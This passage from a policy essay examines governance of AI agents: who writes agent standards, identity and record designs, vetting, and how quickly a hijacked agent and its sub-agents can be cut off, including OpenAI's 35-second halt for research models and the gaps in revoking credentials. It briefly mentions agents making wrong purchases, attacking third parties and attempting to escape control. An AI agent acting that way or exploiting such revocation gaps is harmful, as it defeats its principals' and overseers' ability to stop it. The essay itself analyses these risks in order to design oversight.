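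Companies write standards for the things they need. All ten of the AAIF's projects help people build, run or connect agents. None is mainly a way to identify who an agent acts for, keep records that outsiders can check or report incidents. The AAIF has working groups on identity and traceability, which may eventually produce standards. But its most powerful members include the companies that would face more claims if agents were easier to trace.

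An open standards body would give outsiders a better chance to influence agent standards. A privacy group or a small guesthouse can raise an objection on an IETF mailing list, and the chairs have to deal with it. But the IETF can't make anyone use its standards, and companies may have already settled on one by the time it finishes. The IETF made robots.txt a formal standard 28 years after Koster proposed it, and AI companies can still ignore it.

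Only governments can make companies pay to protect people they have no dealings with, such as the victim of an attack by an anonymous agent. But governments can also require a standard too early, as many did when they backed OSI, or require one that doesn't exist yet. The EU, for example, wrote duties that depended on unfinished standards and then had to propose delaying them. National rules also stop at the border, while an agent in one country can easily buy from a website in another.

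These routes can be combined. Engineers at the IETF wrote the core of the American call-signing standard before Congress required phone companies to adopt it. For agents, a law could require providers to name an agent's principal when a court asks, and leave the format to a standards body. Somebody would still have to check the answers, since phone companies have given false A ratings. Even so, this seems a better way to get traceable agents than waiting for providers to volunteer. Message formats can probably stay with industry, because companies that choose a bad one lose business themselves.

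### Who is missing

Neither the traveller nor the airline has much say in the AAIF. The members it announced in December 2025, February 2026 and October 2026 include banks, software companies and universities, but apparently no airline or consumer organisation. Some members have broader concerns, including Mozilla, the Gates Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, but it isn't their job to ask what happens when an agent buys the wrong ticket.

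The EU helps fund a group called ANEC to represent consumers in standards work. ANEC can join committees and comment on drafts, but it can't vote. A similar group for agent standards would need funding that doesn't depend on agent providers.

Taking part in standards work is hard for small developers because it requires time as well as money. A company with two employees would pay $10,000 for a silver membership if it didn't already belong to the Linux Foundation. It could propose changes to MCP or join an IETF mailing list for free, but following several groups' meetings and drafts could take much of one employee's week. Cloudflare, Google and Ericsson can pay people to do this full time, and their employees wrote several of the main drafts. Open participation therefore helps small companies mostly when they have one specific objection to make.

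Poorer countries face the same shortage of time, as well as the cost of travel. São Paulo State University in Brazil and Indira University in India joined the AAIF in October, but both are non-voting associates. Poorer countries' absence from decisions could affect what gets built first. In Kenya, for example, many people pay with M-Pesa, a mobile money service, rather than a card. AP2 can in principle work with any means of payment, but somebody has to write and test the M-Pesa version, and the companies involved earn their money mostly from cards, cloud computing and stablecoins.

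## How design choices help or hinder oversight

Travellers and guesthouse owners have little say over agent standards, but the design of those standards affects what they can do when an agent goes wrong. Oversight is the ability of principals, affected people and public authorities to see what agents do, stop them and obtain redress. The traveller can see the business-class ticket in their inbox and perhaps stop the agent from buying another, but may never get the $900 back. Someone attacked by a stranger's agent often can't do any of these things.

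Some designs improve oversight for one group but harm another. For example, a public list of every agent's owner would help someone harmed by an agent find a person to sue, but it would also help a stalker track down an owner.

### Naming the traveller or only a company

An identity system can link an agent to the human who uses it, or only to an organisation that answers for it. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, argue that someone harmed by an agent needs a reliable way to reach a specific legal person. Even perfect monitoring of an anonymous agent doesn't give the victim anyone to sue, and damage to the agent's reputation doesn't compensate them.

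An agent can be tied to a company instead of an individual, because a company is also a legal person. If the agent's provider has to pay for any harm the agent causes, or name its customer when a court asks, an airline doesn't need a traveller's name to let the agent in. This protects the traveller's privacy, which matters because, as Chan and colleagues warn, less anonymity can expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers. However, the company might be a shell with no assets, or might never have checked who its customer was.

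China has built a national system that links agents to verified people but hides those people from businesses. The Ministry of Public Security knows who the person is but not which agents they have. The State Information Center knows which agents belong to each pseudonym but not who is behind it. An investigator needs records from both to connect an agent to a person. He et al., who include staff of the organisations involved, wrote before the planned launch in the third quarter of 2026 and report no data on the system's use. They acknowledge that a government able to compel both agencies can identify anyone. They reply that two separate demands at least leave a record, though this offers little reassurance to people who mainly fear the state.

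Hadfield and colleagues propose a similar pseudonym from a third-party registry. A neutral party would hold the principal's details and disclose them only after due legal process. SpruceID suggests that banks or other regulated intermediaries could hold them. An intermediary of this kind could challenge an improper request in court, if the country's courts are independent. For an ordinary purchase, this seems better than giving every seller the traveller's name. An agent that only looks up fares may not need to identify anyone.

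### Central or distributed records

*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) calls for shared monitoring across organisations because nobody can see the whole of an open network the way a developer can see a closed system. With central records, an investigator could quickly spot an agency that keeps booking the wrong cabin. Chan and colleagues add that separate data on agents' transactions could help economists study how agents affect the economy.

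But a central store is a single place for thieves to break into and for officials to search. Its operator could also learn which airlines are losing customers before the airlines' investors do.

Distributed records limit what any one operator can see, but they slow redress because the traveller may have to ask three companies. They also don't guarantee privacy. SpruceID warns that if every request carries the traveller's name, the result is a network of trackers instead of a single one.

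A compromise is to leave the records with the companies and give authorised investigators an index of which company holds which records. The index would still reveal who dealt with whom, so its operator would need strict limits on searches. Such an index is probably worthwhile for payments and other consequential actions, but not for every fare search.

### Open enrolment or vetted agents

Open enrolment lets a student register a new agent in an afternoon, but it also lets a fraudster do so. Vetting requires someone to check the agent or its owner first. *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (2026) proposes a network in which registrars issue credentials and the network keeps records of why each agent appears in its directory. If a listed agent gave dangerous medical advice, a health regulator could use those records to find out who had admitted it.

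Vetting favours large companies, though. If each review cost $200 and a provider released a new version every week, the provider would pay $10,400 a year. That would hardly matter to Google but could be a serious expense for a company with two employees. Reviewing only the first version would be cheaper but would miss later changes.

Open networks have so far built markets faster than rules. *Governance by Design* (2026) checked one open ecosystem, which includes markets where agents find work, against a list of 64 governance functions based on the sociology of Talcott Parsons, and found 12 of them. The ecosystem had the beginnings of an identity system but no working standards for credentials or criteria for membership. The count depends heavily on the list, and a missing function doesn't prove that anyone was harmed.

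Reputation is a common alternative to vetting, but it requires reliable data. If a market had ranked sellers by number of sales, the three x402 wallets that kept paying themselves would have been near the top.

A company that relies on someone else's vetting also can't easily correct it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes shared identity registries and reputation systems as largely immature, and the first ones as likely to be outside the control of the organisations that use them. Hadfield and colleagues would therefore vary the checks with the risk. An agent could look up fares without any checks, but would have to provide more information before opening a bank account or renting AI chips.

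### Optional or default-on safeguards

If most customers accept the recommended settings, as Neely expects, an optional safeguard will mainly protect people who already know they need it. An agent set by default to ask before buying tickets that can't be cancelled would have caught the business-class booking.

Safeguards that are always on can also wear people out. Chan and colleagues note that people ignore warnings that come too often, and tend to trust automated systems without checking them. Another AI system could review most actions instead, but systems that miss fewer problems cost more to run.

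If airlines had to automatically refund every mistaken booking, agent providers would have less reason to prevent mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest borrowing from insurance, for example by having the provider pay a premium or cover the first $50 of each refund.

Someone must also decide what happens when a safeguard fails. If the airline can't reach the list of cancelled credentials, it can refuse all agents and lose legitimate sales, or admit them all, including agents whose principals have just cancelled their credentials. A sensible compromise would be to keep answering fare searches but hold purchases until the airline can reach the list again.

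Hadfield and colleagues would let each service choose how much to verify, from nothing at all to specific details about the agent. This avoids needless checks on simple requests, but it works well only when the service itself bears the loss from a bad decision. A company that rents out computers, for example, may lose nothing if a customer's agent attacks a third party, so its checks should be on by default.

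### Who may cancel an agent's credentials

The traveller should be able to cancel their own agent's authority at any time without giving a reason. It is harder to decide who else may do so against the traveller's wishes. Several kinds of organisation could have this power in practice, even if their main job is something else:

| Point of control | What its operator can stop | What it can't reach |
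|---|---|---|
| Agent provider | Agents that run on its servers | Orders already sent to other companies |
| Registry | Dealings with services that check the registry | Services that don't check |
| Payment firm | Purchases through its network | Free services and other means of payment |
| Log keeper | Sales for which the seller requires a logged record | Actions that nobody has to log |

The power of log operators is easy to overlook. If airlines issued tickets only after a log had accepted the order, the log's operator could shut out a booking agency by rejecting its entries.

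Broad powers would let these organisations stop an attacker quickly, but their mistakes would spread just as fast. Hadfield and colleagues suggest limits on agents' transactions and procedures for freezing accounts linked to rogue agents. They also warn that overly strict rules could push agents towards cryptocurrencies, where there is less oversight.

Few proposals explain how an owner could appeal. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes an independent registry whose operator owes duties to a court or regulator, so the owner would at least have somewhere to complain. It also says that no widely trusted issuer of agent credentials exists yet and that no single operator has the standing to create one.

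A registry could separate emergency suspension from permanent cancellation. It could suspend an agent at once, tell the owner why, and have an outside reviewer decide the appeal within 24 hours. A booking agency that sells $20,000 a day would then lose about $20,000 in sales to a mistaken suspension, compared with $600,000 if the appeal took a month. The registry shouldn't have sole control over who the reviewer is, and it should compensate owners for careless suspensions.

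A service can restrict an agent without suspending it entirely. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) would allow services to do this when an agent higher in the chain has been compromised, even before anyone formally cancels the lower agent's credential. For example, the airline might let the agency's agent look up existing bookings but not make new ones.

### Fifteen minutes and 9,000 actions

Even a justified cancellation takes time to reach the services that accept the credential. Suppose the airline refreshes its cancellation list every 15 minutes, and the traveller cancels their hijacked agent's credential just after a refresh. At 10 actions a second, the agent can take 10 × 900 = 9,000 actions before the next refresh. If the cancellation came at a random moment between refreshes, the average would be 4,500.

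Most of these actions might be harmless searches, but if one in 1,000 bought a $340 ticket, the traveller would have nine tickets and a bill for $3,060. A person clicking once every 10 seconds could take only 90 actions in the same time.

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) gives a general rule that the number of unauthorised actions is at most the agent's speed multiplied by how long its credential remains usable. Refreshing the list every minute would reduce the maximum from 9,000 to 600. Parakhin prefers to limit the number of actions rather than the time. If a credential works only 50 times before the agent has to renew it, a cancelled agent can take at most 50 more actions, however fast it is.

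Parakhin simulated an agent that took 100 actions per time step. With a credential that lasted 60 steps, it took 6,000 unauthorised actions. Sending the cancellation immediately still allowed 500, because the message took five steps to arrive. The limit of 50 actions held exactly. These simulations mostly confirm the arithmetic, since the agents followed fixed rules on a simulated network. Parakhin also works for Okta, which sells identity systems.

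If a credential covers only 50 actions, an agent taking 10 actions a second would have to renew it every five seconds. Parakhin estimates the extra work at 2% to 10%. The issuer would also have to be available all the time, and it would learn when the agent was busy. The agent could still buy 50 tickets on one credential, so the traveller would also need a spending limit.

### Cancelling the sub-agents too

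Suppose the hijacked agent has already created 20 sub-agents, each of which can take 10 actions a second, as the parent can, and has its own credential that lasts an hour. If the airline's list includes only the parent, the sub-agents can take 20 × 10 × 3,600 = 720,000 actions before their credentials expire. If the airline knows that they depend on the parent, it can block them all at the next refresh, after at most 180,000 actions. Parakhin's limit applies to each credential separately, so 20 sub-agents limited to 50 actions each could take 1,000 in total.

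Stopping every program may still not be enough. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task that has left a message in another company's queue and reserved something there. In the flight example, the traveller's agent might have asked the agency to hold a seat and buy it at midnight. If the traveller then cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees the agent shut down, the agency still buys the ticket at midnight. MCP and A2A both let a client ask to cancel a task, but neither guarantees that all the work behind it has stopped.

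Zhu and Wang propose that every company still able to act on the old authority should block new actions under it and account for everything the company has already accepted. The traveller would get confirmation only when every company on the list had done so. If one didn't answer, the result would be "indeterminate", never success. In their tests, a scheduled action still went through when the system only requested cancellation or only ended the authority at its source. The action failed when the receiving service had also set a block. The method covers only the services on the list, and it can't undo a ticket the airline has already issued.

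Cancelling everything below an agent can cancel too much, because the agency's agent may be working for hundreds of other travellers. *VERA* (2026) would cancel only the link through which authority passed, and leave an agent active if it still had authority from someone else. The agency's agent could no longer buy for this traveller but could finish its other bookings.

Credentials that need regular renewal are a simpler safeguard. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) discusses an earlier design in which a sub-agent's credential stays valid only while its parent keeps proving that it is active. If the design required a new proof every 30 seconds, the 20 sub-agents could take at most 6,000 actions after their parent stopped. This safeguard works only if the parent stops, so somebody must be able to cut off a hijacked parent.

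### Thirty-five seconds inside one company

OpenAI can stop its own research models much faster than the airline in this example could block an agent. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model in a research job can keep producing output for at most 35 seconds after an order to halt. At 10 actions a second, it would take up to 350 actions in that time, compared with 9,000 in the airline example.

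OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system responsible, which tracks research jobs across the company. Each time a job requests more output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job may continue. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the delay comes from stored copies of earlier permissions, much as with the airline's saved list, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. If Control Room fails, the models stop. The 35-second figure applies to research, and OpenAI has separate controls for its customer-facing services.

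This works because OpenAI owns the whole system and every job has to come back to it for more output. No one has equivalent control across companies. The traveller's agent provider can shut down its own agent but not the agency's, and it can't remove an order from the airline's queue. The companies also have no common deadline for acting on each other's cancellations.

Card networks come closest to letting someone cancel an agent's authority quickly, since an issuer can block a card and decline the next charge within seconds. To do the same for other actions, companies would need a shared format for cancellations, a record of everyone who received authority from the agent, and a contract or law that set a deadline for carrying out cancellations. Each cancellation could apply only to authority that came from one principal, so no one would need the power to shut off all agents, which would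 itself be dangerous.

### Whether infrastructure mostly speeds up deployment

Chan and colleagues hope that shared infrastructure will both encourage people to adopt agents and make agents safer. Critics could object that it will do more to increase adoption than to improve safety. Suppose agents make 10 million bookings a year and get 0.2% of them wrong, which is 20,000 mistakes. If new infrastructure halved the error rate but tripled the number of bookings, agents would make 30,000 mistakes a year.

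Supporters can reply that the extra bookings also have benefits, and that more of the 30,000 travellers might get refunds. Companies are already deploying agents, so waiting wouldn't keep the number at 10 million. But adoption so far supports the critics, because MCP and A2A, the protocols that connect agents, have spread well ahead of shared systems for identity, records or redress.

Services could encourage safeguards by giving better access to agents that have them. An airline might let agents book faster if their providers accept cancellations within a minute and pay for their agents' mistakes. Hadfield and colleagues propose that AI companies publish regular reports on how their models behave after release, including misuse, reliability and attempts to escape control. Quarterly reports could show whether incidents were growing faster than use, though a company that writes its own report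 may leave out the worst incidents.

### False assurance

A badge can make people trust an agent more than the checks behind it justify. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. They also cite a 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman, which found that sites certified by TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Dishonest sites had the most to gain from a badge, and the checks were too weak to keep them out. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission said that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised.

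The same could happen with agents, because few travellers will know that a valid signature does not show whether an agent is good at booking flights. Certifiers could limit themselves to claims they can test, such as "this provider answers refund requests within two days", and avoid words like "safe". Somebody also has to inspect the certifiers, who should lose money when they are careless. Narrow claims would make false assurance less likely, but they are harder to advertise, so certifiers will be tempted to promise more.

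### Surveillance and exclusion

An identity system built to trace criminals could also help a government find its critics, or help a dominant company keep out its competitors. SpruceID warns that if a government agency both issues agents' credentials and runs the system that processes them, it could see every transaction. Companies can gain similar power by holding reputation records. Chan and colleagues note that a restaurant can't move its Yelp profile to Google, and a booking agent might also be unable to take its good record to another platform.

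Others may be left out because they have no suitable identity document. SpruceID counts more than 840 million people eligible for digital credentials of the kind agents could use, up from about 65 million in 2021 but still only around a tenth of the world's population. Hadfield and colleagues add that people without agents may face new checks to prove they are human. Flanagan mentions people who use agents because a disability makes websites hard to navigate. If a site blocked unregistered agents, some of these people might lose access altogether.

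The usual replies are to collect less data, use pseudonyms, separate the companies that issue credentials from those that check them, and keep a way to deal with a human. These measures would protect people well against curious companies, but much less against a government that can change the law or order every intermediary to hand over its records. The objection is therefore a strong argument against requiring a verified human identity for every agent, but a weaker one against requiring an accountable organisation for large payments.

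### Agents that stay outside

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run an agent privately. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that no intermediary can monitor such an agent. An identity system might therefore burden honest users without covering the most worrying agents.

However, a private agent still needs services for most tasks, and those services can require a mandate or a named customer. Chan and colleagues add that incident reports from those services could reveal harm that nobody else would see, though not necessarily who caused it.

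Many people will run their own agents for good reasons, such as keeping medical questions off a company's servers. A system that accepted only large providers' agents would shut these people out and give them a reason to avoid it. A better system would let them get a credential from a bank or another intermediary while keeping the agent on their own computer.

None of this helps much when the victim never agreed to deal with the agent, as in the attack on Hugging Face. That attack led back to OpenAI, but one from a privately run model might leave investigators with no company to ask.
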